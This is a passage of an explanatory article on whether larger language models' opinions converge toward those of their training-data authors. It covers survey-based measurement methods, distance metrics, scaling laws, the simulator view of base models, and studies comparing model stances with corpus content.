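# Whether larger language models converge toward the views of their data's authors

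## What the question means and how a model's opinions are measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on trillions of words, most of them written by people, and then usually adjust it using example answers and ratings. The finished program will answer questions about abortion, taxes or whether the press can be trusted. Because those answers derive from human writing, researchers ask whose opinions they resemble, and whether the resemblance grows as models get larger.

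In October 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,111 US adults how much confidence they had in journalists to act in the public's best interests (*Trust in Science Survey*, 2026). Of these, 8% chose "a great deal", 39% "a fair amount", 36% "not too much" and 17% "no confidence at all". Those four shares are the opinion distribution of US adults on the question. Suppose someone puts the same question to a small and a large model and turns each model's answers into four shares too. In this invented example, the small model gives 23, 39, 36 and 2%, and the large one 8, 64, 11 and 17%. These figures don't show whether the large model is closer to the views of the people who wrote its training text, because US adults are not the same group as those people, and a different way of questioning the models might have produced different shares. Standard measures even disagree about which model is closer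 to US adults.

### Training and scale

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, a model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The loss is the average penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. A base model has had only this training. Given the words "I think journalists are", it continues the way such sentences tend to, perhaps in the voice of a columnist, an angry commenter or a character in a novel.

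Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document the whole path for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base models saw up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then 50 or 100 billion more that taught them to handle long documents. The chat version went through three further steps:

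- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers.
- In preference tuning, it receives pairs of answers, and training makes the better one of each pair more probable.
- In reinforcement learning, it earns rewards for good answers, for example for a correct solution to a mathematics problem.

Other developers arrange the steps differently, so "post-trained" covers models with quite different histories. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models through post-training, including an Apertus model that had reinforcement learning before preference tuning and an Olmo 3 variant that skipped fine-tuning.

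"Larger" is also ambiguous: it can mean more parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, or more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, so the same compute can train a big model on a little text or a small one on a lot. A model with more parameters can even take less compute to train. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, all trained on about 36 trillion tokens. The largest uses only 22 billion of its parameters for any one token, so by this rule its pretraining took less compute than that of the 32-billion-parameter model, which uses them all.

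Controlled studies of compute also use models far smaller than commercial systems. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) compares 85 models that took between 10^18 and 10^20 operations to train. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, five million times the top of that range.

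### Whose opinions

The surveyed public is the easiest target to observe. Pew mails invitations to randomly chosen home addresses and weights the replies so that the sample matches the population on age, education, race, religion, party and past vote, among other things. The result is still an estimate. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 3% for two surveys in early 2026, counting everyone who declined or dropped out at any stage as a nonrespondent. Weighting corrects for the traits Pew includes, but not for whatever else makes a person willing to answer polls.

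People who write online are a different population, and the text they produce is another target, because training gives more weight to people who write more. Suppose 90 people with a fair amount of confidence in journalists each write one post about it, and ten people with none write 20 posts each. Those ten are 10% of the writers but produce 69% of the posts. A post may also quote or mock an opinion that its writer does not hold.

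Developers then change the mixture of training data. The Qwen team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and safety, among other things, to decide what to include. It also used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and code. No person wrote those passages, so "the authors' views" applies to them only indirectly, through the human writing used to train the earlier models.

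Post-training adds more people whose views can influence a model's opinions. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) lists crowd workers and developers, along with internet users, as sources of those opinions. Annotators, the crowd workers who rate answers, are paid to judge which answer is better, not to state what they believe. Sometimes a model does the judging. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the preference data for Olmo 3's chat version include pairs that a GPT model judged.

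Developers also write down how they want a model to behave, and those intentions are another possible target. They need not include a distribution of opinions. If developers instruct a model to present both sides of a dispute or decline to choose, and it follows those instructions perfectly, it will not produce four shares to compare with Pew's.

### Getting an opinion distribution out of a model

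The most common method is to measure the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used it in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* on OpinionQA, a question set they assembled from Pew polls. They give the model a question with its options lettered A to D, end the prompt where the answer should come, and record the probability the model gives each letter as the next token. They ignore all other tokens and rescale the letters' probabilities to sum to one. If A to D receive 0.10, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, the opinion distribution is 20%, 60%, 16% and 4%.

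The letters that label the options can also affect the answers, however. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models. All the models favoured or avoided the letter "A" to some degree regardless of what it stood for, and this bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Base models with more parameters spread their answers more evenly, which could be mistaken for greater realism. The trend disappeared when the researchers shuffled the options and averaged over the orders, and base models of every size then gave close to uniform answers. Without shuffling, a comparison of a small model with a large one may mostly measure how well each handles multiple choice.

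A second method collects many free answers. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) give a base model an interview transcript that stops just before the participant's reply. They generate 100 continuations per question, and another model assigns each one to a survey option. This avoids the option letters but introduces other errors. The sorting model's choice matched a human annotator's in 74% of 200 test cases, and between 13 and 21% of continuations, depending on the base model, fitted no option.

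Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, use a variant that takes less computation, in which the model writes 30 answers as one string of letters. A sample this small can vary a good deal by chance. Even 30 draws from the true human distribution differed from it by an average of 11.5% of answers.

Researchers can also ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each option. The reply is a prediction about other people, so a model can correctly state that 17% of Americans have no confidence in journalists even if it never gives that answer when asked for its own view. Grief-Albert and colleagues call this task "estimation" and call answering as individual respondents "emulation".

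The choice of method can reverse a conclusion about how well a model represents a group's opinions. Meister and colleagues asked GPT-4 to represent particular groups, and measured what share of its answers would have to change to match the group's real ones. The share was 55% when they used the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, and 23% when the model stated the distribution of answers. Giving every option an equal share scored 36%, so GPT-4 did worse than a uniform guess by the first method and better by the second. In a simpler test, they told models how biased a coin was and asked for a flip. The letter probabilities were far from the stated bias, while strings of 30 flips and stated probabilities came much closer. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight methods over 32 million simulated answers and advise against using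 token probabilities to simulate survey respondents.

Whatever the method, the prompt may or may not indicate whose view to give. If it doesn't, the model gives its default answer, which is evidence of whose views it expresses unprompted. Steering the model means indicating whose view to give, and the answer is then evidence of whose views it can reproduce. Santurkar and colleagues steered models with an earlier survey answer that revealed, say, party membership, with a short biographical reply, or with an instruction to pretend to be, for example, a Democrat. Meister and colleagues also tried showing the model a group's real answers to five similar questions.

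### Measuring the distance

Let p stand for the public's shares on the journalist question and q for a model's.

Entropy measures how evenly answers are spread:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For US adults, the entropy is 1.79 bits, close to the maximum of 2 bits for four options. Entropy ignores which option gets which share, so a model with the public's four shares in reverse order would have the same entropy as the public.

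KL divergence measures how badly q predicts answers drawn from p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)

For the small model, only the first and last options contribute: 0.08 × log₂(0.08/0.23) + 0.17 × log₂(0.17/0.02) = 0.40. The result is this high mainly because the model gives 2% to an answer that 17% of people chose. If the model had given that answer 0%, the divergence would be infinite. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put the model first and the population second, which would make the figure 0.29.

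Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The small model is 15 points too high on "a great deal" and 15 too low on "no confidence at all", which gives 0.15. The large model is 25 points too low on "not too much" and 25 too high on "a fair amount", which gives 0.25.

Wasserstein distance also counts how far the answers must travel. With Pᵢ and Qᵢ for the running totals of the shares up to option i,

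W(p, q) = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃|

The small model misplaces 15% by three options, which gives a distance of 0.45, while the large model misplaces 25% by one option, which gives 0.25.

| | Shares (%) | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 8, 39, 36, 17 | 1.79 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small model (invented) | 23, 39, 36, 2 | 1.66 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
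| Large model (invented) | 8, 64, 11, 17 | 1.49 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Uniform baseline | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 2.00 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The large model's answers are farther from the public's than the small model's by total variation distance, but closer by Wasserstein distance. Santurkar and colleagues prefer Wasserstein distance because most poll options have an order, and choosing an adjacent option should count as a smaller difference than choosing the opposite one. Total variation distance makes more sense when the options have no order, as with the parties in an election. Ahnert and colleagues use one or the other depending on whether the options are ordered.

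The uniform guess in the bottom row contains no information about journalists or Americans, yet it has the lowest KL divergence of the three because Americans are so divided on this question. Santurkar and colleagues convert Wasserstein distance into a score from 0 to 1 by dividing it by its maximum, here 3, and subtracting the result from 1. The large model scores 0.92 and the uniform guess 0.91, so a score above 0.9 means little unless it is compared with the uniform guess's score.

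### Three senses of convergence

Read literally, the claim that larger models converge toward people's views means that their answers get closer to the distribution of answers people give. The claim must specify which people and how closeness is measured, and it normally concerns the models' default answers.

Writers also use "convergence" when models approach one another, which can happen even if the models don't resemble any group of people. Two models that always answer "a fair amount" have a total variation distance of zero from each other but 0.61 from US adults. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models from two companies all fitted the same groups best, such as people with lower incomes and political moderates, and suggested that the models mimic similar pools of web writers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that those groups' survey answers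 are the most evenly spread across the options, so models that answer almost at random would fit them best regardless of who wrote the training text.

Finally, larger models may get better at imitating a named group. Ziems and colleagues test this with the World Values Survey, an international poll. They describe a group by country, sex, age, education, class, religiosity and urban or rural residence, then check how well a model predicts that group's answers. A model can get better at predicting the answers of both rural Nigerians and urban Canadians without its default answers moving toward those of either group.

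## Why lower prediction error should bring a model closer to its authors, and where the argument breaks

Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities toward the frequencies in its training text, and larger models get closer to those frequencies. Since people wrote most of the text, it seems to follow that larger models get closer to what people think. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. The average training loss equals the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence from the text to the model.
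2. The divergence shrinks as parameters and training tokens grow.
3. So a larger model comes closer to the text distribution.
4. The text expresses the views of the people who wrote it.
5. So a larger model comes closer to those people's views.

The argument's claim about loss rests on an exact mathematical identity and a well-supported empirical pattern. The inference from matching the authors' text to matching their views is much weaker. A model could match its training text perfectly and still give answers that don't match those of any population.

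### From lower loss to the text distribution

Let x be a stretch of text and y the token that follows it. Write p(y|x) for how often y follows x in the text, and q(y|x) for the probability the model gives it. The penalty at each token is −ln q(y|x), in units called nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). Averaging over the text splits the penalty into two parts:

average of −ln q(y|x) = average of −ln p(y|x) + average of ln [p(y|x) / q(y|x)]

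The left side is the loss. On the right, the first term is the entropy of the text and the second is the KL divergence from the text to the model. Only the divergence depends on the model. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that adding parameters and data therefore does not change the entropy.

Suppose that after a given context, the text supports a policy one time in three and opposes it two times in three. A model that assigns 50% to each continuation has an average loss of 0.69 nats there. Assigning 33% to support and 67% to opposition reduces the loss to 0.64, which is the entropy and therefore the lowest loss any model can reach. Assigning 5% and 95% raises it to 1.03. Pretraining thus penalises a model for exaggerating a majority as well as for missing one, which is the best reason to expect a base model to reproduce disagreement in the right proportions.

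How fast the divergence shrinks is an empirical matter. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E estimates the entropy of the text. The term with N is the extra loss that remains because a network of limited size cannot represent the text distribution exactly, and the term with D is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants fitted the data badly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. They read 240 data points off one of the original figures and estimated E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With their constants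 the formula gives the following losses, in nats per token. The last row has the size and training text of Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Extra loss from size | Extra loss from data | Remaining divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 70 billion | 20 billion | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
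| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Adding parameters alone takes the model less than halfway to the text distribution. The rest of the improvement requires more text. A derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with compute, because the estimates of α and β are nearly equal. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate this ratio at about 20, as in the first and last rows.

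The exact figures are less reliable than the trend. Nobody can observe E directly, and with the original constants the remaining divergence in the last row would be 0.23 instead of 0.16. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) interpreted the shrinking part of the loss as a KL divergence, but could not get a meaningful estimate of the entropy of language even from the largest models of the time. This interpretation also assumes that an infinitely large transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, could match the data exactly.

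Forecasts are even less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other curves that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further they extrapolate in compute. So larger models do approach the text distribution, but it is uncertain how far today's largest models are from it.

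### What an average conceals

A low average loss does not guarantee that a model predicts opinions well. The loss averages over every token in the text, including code, recipes and the second halves of long words, and contexts that call for an opinion on abortion make up a tiny part of it. Suppose a model's loss exceeds the entropy by an average of 0.05 nats per token, and the whole excess falls on contexts that are one in a million. The average excess in those contexts is 0.05 / 0.000001 = 50,000 nats, which means that the model gives the true continuation practically no probability.

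Less extreme errors can also matter. If 90% of the text in some context supports a policy and the model assigns support a probability of 50%, its excess loss there is 0.37 nats. If one in a million contexts is like this, correcting the error lowers the average loss by less than a millionth of a nat, which is too little for a developer monitoring the loss to notice.

KL divergence is the mean log ratio of a text's true probability to the probability the model gives it, so a low value still allows large errors on a small share of text. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on that share. The fraction of text to which the model gives no more than 1/N of its true probability cannot exceed KL / (ln N − 1). For a divergence of 0.05 and N = 100, the limit is 1.4%, which is small but could include every political question in the text. The limit also weakens as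 texts get longer, because divergence adds up across tokens. At 0.05 nats per token, a 500-token essay has a divergence of 25 nats, and the limit rises above 100%.

In practice, models can do better than this. On a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that models covered the tail well despite a large divergence, and they prove that next-token prediction favours good coverage. They also found that coverage could get worse during training even as the divergence kept falling.

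Nobody knows the true probabilities of English sentences, which makes errors on rare text hard to measure. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022), LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell avoided this problem by training one model on 1.5 million web sentences and treating its output as a language whose probabilities they could compute. They then trained new models on a million sentences of that language. The new models gave too little probability to sentences they had not seen, especially the rarest ones. More training data reduced the problem but did not remove it, and a larger network did only slightly better. All the models were about the size of GPT-2, which is very small by current standards, so the size of the effect may be different in larger models.

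Henighan and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. When they increased the size of image models, the loss on individual images fell in the same way as the average, and they expected other kinds of data to behave similarly. But image data is rarely as lopsided as the distribution of opinions online. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) offers a theory that better suits this case. It treats data as a collection of patterns, a few common and a great many rare, and describes scaling as learning progressively rarer ones. A small model would then learn what most posts about a policy sound like, and only a much larger one would learn what a small religious community says about it. This is consistent with Ziems and colleagues' finding that predictions improve fastest for groups well represented in English web text.

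### Text does not count people

A model with no errors left, even in rare contexts, would still give prolific writers more weight because it would match the text, and they wrote more of it. Suppose 60 of 100 people support a policy and 40 oppose it, and each opponent writes three times as much as each supporter. The text then contains 60 units of support and 120 of opposition, so the model would assign support a probability of 60 / 180 = 33%, although 60% of the writers are in favour.

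Scale can't correct this, because a larger model approximates the same wrong target more closely. Scale can even move the model further from the writers' views. A poorly trained model that gives 50% to each side is 10 points away from those views. As it improves and approaches 33%, the gap grows to 27 points.

Developers then choose how often to use each source. Hoffmann and colleagues report that over 1.4 trillion tokens, Chinchilla's training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but through only about a fifth of the news collection. A sentence in Wikipedia therefore had about 16 times the weight of the same sentence in a news article. The developers chose these proportions for reasons unrelated to public opinion, but their choice determines whose sentences the model fits best.

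### One model, many authors

Equal weights would not make a model learn one average opinion either, because the text before each token carries evidence about who is writing. The text can be treated as a mixture over authors a:

p(y|x) = Σₐ p(a|x) p(y|a, x)

The probability that y follows x is the sum, over all authors, of the probability that the author wrote x times the probability that they would continue with y. By Bayes' rule, p(a|x) is proportional to p(a) p(x|a), so an author gets more weight if they write a lot and if x sounds like them.

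In a simple example, half the text comes from a group in which 90% support a policy, and half from a group in which 10% do. The groups use somewhat different vocabulary, so a typical paragraph is enough to identify its author's group with 95% confidence. A model that can't use these differences does best by assigning support a probability of 50% every time, for a loss of 0.69 nats per answer. A stronger model assigns 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% after one group's paragraphs and 14% after the other's, which lowers the loss to 0.40.

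The stronger model's answers still average 50% across all paragraphs, the same as the overall share in the text. But after a typical paragraph, its answer is now above or below 50%. It lowered its prediction error by moving away from the average view.

A survey question with lettered options looks like an exam, a quiz or a pollster's questionnaire, so a model's default answer partly reflects what tends to follow that format in its training text. Chang and Bergen (2023) reviewed more than 250 studies, mainly of base models, in *Language Model Behavior*. They concluded that predictions depend heavily on context and that slight changes in wording can lead to false or offensive text.

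*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-types believe a different set, and O-types believe both, contradictions included. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network on them without author labels. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author. A simple classifier identified an article's author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

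Taken together, the network's articles came close to the true mix of one third for each type of author, as the argument for convergence implies. But in the encyclopedia, unlike on the web, all three types write the same amount and state only what they believe. Even then, the mix appears only across many articles, because each article follows one author's beliefs. Andreas argues that beliefs exist only for the individual authors a model imitates in context, not for the model as a whole.

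For evidence from real models, Andreas uses a test by Lin and colleagues, made up of questions whose most common answer online is false. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20%. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions.

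With the ordinary prompt, larger models gave false answers more often than smaller ones. On the same test, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model with lower prediction error answered more accurately. Without examples in the prompt, Chinchilla gave 43.6% correct answers, compared with 29.5% for Gopher, which has four times the parameters but was trained on a quarter of the text. A better fit to text evidently doesn't determine whether a model's default answers become more or less truthful.

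### The simulator view and its critics

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) extends the idea of many authors by describing a base model as a simulator that can play any of a vast range of characters, drawn from the novels, interviews, news articles and other text in its training data. On this view, a prompt leaves a distribution of characters who might plausibly be speaking, and the conversation gradually narrows it.

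They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while, then gives up and asks what the object was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well, because it had never settled on one. They argue that there is likewise "no such thing as the true authentic voice" of a base model. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) contrasts this with people, who play different roles in different company but have a stable self behind them.

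If this is right, a survey of a base model measures a combination of model and prompt. The results can still be regular, because the same questionnaire gives the same distribution over likely authors each time. This may be why base models from different companies resembled the same groups in Santurkar and colleagues' tests. But another prompt would make other authors likely, and there is no more reason to treat one result as the model's own opinion than the other.

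Shanahan and colleagues limit the account to base models and say it is unclear how reinforcement learning affects it, since the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down. This is a serious limitation because the assistants most people use have had a great deal of post-training, much of it aimed at a single character, so an assistant might have something closer to a fixed view of its own. Shanahan and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in the twenty-questions example, since a chatbot that first writes down an object in a hidden monologue has a fixed answer from the start.

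Andreas is also cautious about how well real models infer their authors. The evidence covers narrow features, such as whether a product review is positive, and is limited to English. Models of the time contradicted themselves in ways no coherent author would. One wrote that the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that the mother had always made it for them as a child. Current models rarely make such crude mistakes, but avoiding contradictions is much easier than inferring what a stranger thinks about taxes from how they write about football.

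The simulator view also risks fitting any result, because somebody can always describe a character who would have given the model's answer. The view becomes testable only when its proponents specify in advance which cues will change an answer and by how much. The mixture formula implies one such prediction, that answers should depend more on cues about the author as models get better at prediction.

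### What people write and what they believe

Even when a model correctly identifies an author, it may get the author's opinion wrong. In Andreas's general account of how text arises, people have beliefs and desires, form an intention to communicate something, and then write. Training data contain only the writing, which may not reflect the writer's beliefs. A lawyer argues for a client, a student defends an assigned position, and a novelist invents a bigot's dialogue. Andreas adds that some text has no particular communicative purpose and some comes from automated processes.

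Training text can also misrepresent opinion because some people stay silent. Suppose 70 of 100 people privately support a policy and 30 oppose it, but half the supporters are afraid to say so. If everyone else writes one sincere post, there are 35 posts in favour and 30 against, or about 54% support. A population with 54% support in which everybody posts would produce the same proportions, so a model trained on these posts can't distinguish the two populations, however large it is.

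Other text may help, such as newspaper reports of a secret ballot in which 70% voted for the policy. A model could learn that figure and give it when asked, but it would still continue a typical post about the policy the way such posts usually do.

### From probabilities to answers

A base model produces probabilities, and a separate procedure turns them into text. Chang and Bergen describe the common ones. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Temperature sampling draws tokens at random after adjusting their probabilities:

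q_T(i) = qᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ qⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature T of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour whatever is already most probable. The perfect model of the lopsided text gives support a probability of 33% and opposition 67%, a ratio of 1 to 2. At a temperature of 0.5 the ratio becomes 1 to 4, so 20% of answers express support. At 0.2 it becomes 1 to 32, and only 3% do. Under greedy decoding, none do. The policy is supported by 60% of the people, 33% of their text and, at a temperature of 0.2, 3% of the model's answers, even though the model fits the text perfectly.

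Another common procedure, nucleus sampling, keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen probability. If a model reproduced US adults' confidence in journalists exactly, it would give the four options probabilities of 39, 36, 17 and 8%. With a threshold of 90%, nucleus sampling would keep only the first three, which total 92%, and the model would never output the fourth, "a great deal" of confidence.

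Researchers can avoid these distortions by reading the probabilities directly or sampling at a temperature of 1. The distortion is harder to calculate for answers several sentences long, because the adjustment applies at every token and early wording can commit the rest of the answer to one side.

### The claim that survives

A narrower claim with testable consequences withstands these objections. As parameters and training text grow together, a base model's probabilities get closer, on average, to the way its training text continues, probably sooner for common kinds of text than for rare ones.

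As prediction error falls, a base model's default answer to a prompt should move toward whatever usually follows that prompt in the training text. Whether this brings its answers closer to poll results depends on the topic. If the text leans further toward opposition than the public does, as in the example of the prolific opponents, the match with the public may get worse with scale. If a small model starts out further from the public than the text is, the match should improve. A single trend across all poll questions would therefore be surprising.

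Steering should improve more dependably, especially for groups that write a lot or that others describe often and accurately. The same process should make larger base models more responsive to hints about who is speaking, including hints that researchers give unintentionally. Two wordings of the same survey question may therefore produce answers that differ more in a large model than in a small one.

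The choice of training data should also matter more with scale, since larger models fit their data more closely. Large base models trained on the same text should come to agree with one another. The claim predicts little about post-trained models, because preference training rewards the answers raters prefer, whether or not those answers are likely continuations of the training text.

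## Whether models match the political content of their training text

Most research on models' opinions compares their answers with polls. To test whether models reproduce the views in their training text, researchers have to compare the answers with the text itself, which few developers release. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose very little about their training data. But some open projects release their whole training corpus, so anyone can check whether a model that favours stricter gun laws, for example, learned from documents that mostly favour them too.

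### Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. In an earlier survey, at least 1,500 Americans had said whether they agreed with the Court's decision in each case, based on a plain-language description. Xu and colleagues put the same questions to eight post-trained models, including GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and two versions of OLMo, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They varied the wording and the order of the options and collected 30 answers per case. They measured a model's position on a case as the share of its answers that agreed with the Court's decision.

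They estimated the positions of five training corpora in three steps:

1. They searched each corpus for keywords. For *Baze v. Rees*, a case about execution by lethal injection, these were "lethal injection", "capital punishment" and the names of the two parties. In Dolma, the corpus behind the OLMo models, the searches yielded between 57 and 2,005 usable documents per case.
2. Llama 3 70B rated each document from 1 (strongly against the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly in favour), or marked it as unrelated.
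3. They averaged the ratings for each case and converted the average to a scale from 0 to 1.

The ratings were fairly reliable. Their rank correlation with a human annotator's ratings was 0.68, compared with 0.76 between two human annotators on a smaller sample.

The training text and public opinion sometimes fall on opposite sides of an issue, in which case a model can't match both. In *Baze v. Rees*, 79% of survey respondents agreed with the Court that lethal injection was constitutional, while the Dolma documents averaged 2.25, on the opposing side of the midpoint.

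To see which one the models followed, Xu and colleagues used the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is the model's support for the Court in case i, yᵢ is the support in the corpus or among the public, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all 32 cases. A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. The two OLMo models had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma. Most models had no significant correlation with the answers of the public, Democrats or Republicans.

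A model that correlates significantly with its corpus but not with the public does not necessarily resemble the corpus more. With 32 cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.35 to be significant, so 0.36 would be significant and 0.34 would not, although they are practically equal. The two correlations also share the same model answers and cases, so their errors are related, and a test for independent samples would be inaccurate. The Williams test corrects for this by including the correlation between the corpus and the public.

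The correction changes some conclusions. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, a public corpus that stands in for its undisclosed training data, and 0.48 with Democrats, but the Williams test found no significant difference between the two. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the public, but this correlation was not significantly different from its correlations with the corpora. GPT-4o and both OLMo models had significantly stronger correlations with the corpora Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR than with the surveyed groups.

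All the models except T0 and the multilingual BLOOMZ resemble Dolma, including GPT-4o, whose training data is unknown outside OpenAI. Only the OLMo models are known to have trained on Dolma. Because Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR have very similar political content, the study supports the claim that models resemble English web text in general, but it gives little reason to think that a model resembles its own corpus more than another corpus.

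The scoring also has weaknesses. Llama 3 70B both rated the documents and was one of the models under test, so any political slant in its ratings could make its answers appear to match the text. The average rating hides disagreement, because a case whose documents are all neutral gets the same score as one whose documents split evenly between strong support and strong opposition.

### Eight policy issues

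In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (September 2025, since revised), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled documents at random instead of searching by keyword. They chose three model families whose training texts don't overlap: Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters), Falcon2 (11 billion) and Pythia (12 billion). Two language models together labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral by the standards of US party politics.

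| Training text | Used for | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, fine-tuning | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
| Pairs of answers | Olmo 3, preference tuning | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

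Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, and by the most in the post-training data, which contain less political material. The estimated ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents in the pretraining data may be too low, because on a test set of news articles, the labelling models found 75% of the right-leaning articles but 59% of the left-leaning ones, and labelled many of the articles they missed as neutral.

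A left-leaning document need not take a left-wing position on every issue, so Ceron and colleagues also measured positions on eight policies. A language model judged whether each document supported or opposed a policy, and they computed a stance score:

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

S is the number of supporting documents and O is the number of opposing ones. A score of 1 means all documents with a position support the policy, and −1 means all oppose it.

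To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. One is that childcare should be free for at least three days a week, and agreeing with it counts as support for a larger welfare state. They paraphrased, negated and reversed each statement and combined it with 12 instructions, which produced 2,160 answers per statement.

The correlation between models' stances and those in their training text averaged 0.88. The Olmo 3 base model had a correlation of 0.92 with its main pretraining text, and the Falcon2 base model had one of 0.88. The fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 had a correlation of 0.96 with the example answers used to fine-tune it. Pythia's correlation of 0.66 with the Pile was not statistically significant. Many of Pythia's answers were unusable, and it had no significant stance on four of the eight issues.

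### What eight points can show

Each of these correlations rests on eight points, one per policy. To get an approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation, we convert r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert the two results back. For r = 0.88 and n = 8, the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be moderate or almost perfect. Pythia's interval runs from −0.09 to 0.93, which is compatible with no relationship and also with one as strong as Falcon2's, so its result doesn't show that Pythia departs from its training text.

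The average of 0.88 is also less informative than it looks because it covers seven pairs of models and texts, five of which involve versions of Olmo 3.

The eight points aren't independent tests either. Four of the policies are left-wing and four right-wing, and the training texts lean left on all of them. The document counts that Ceron and colleagues report for the Pile show how closely a model could match its training text just by leaning left. The last column adds an imaginary model that always takes the left-wing side.

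| Policy | Documents in favour | Documents against | Stance of the Pile | Imaginary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger welfare state | 971 | 447 | 0.37 | 1 |
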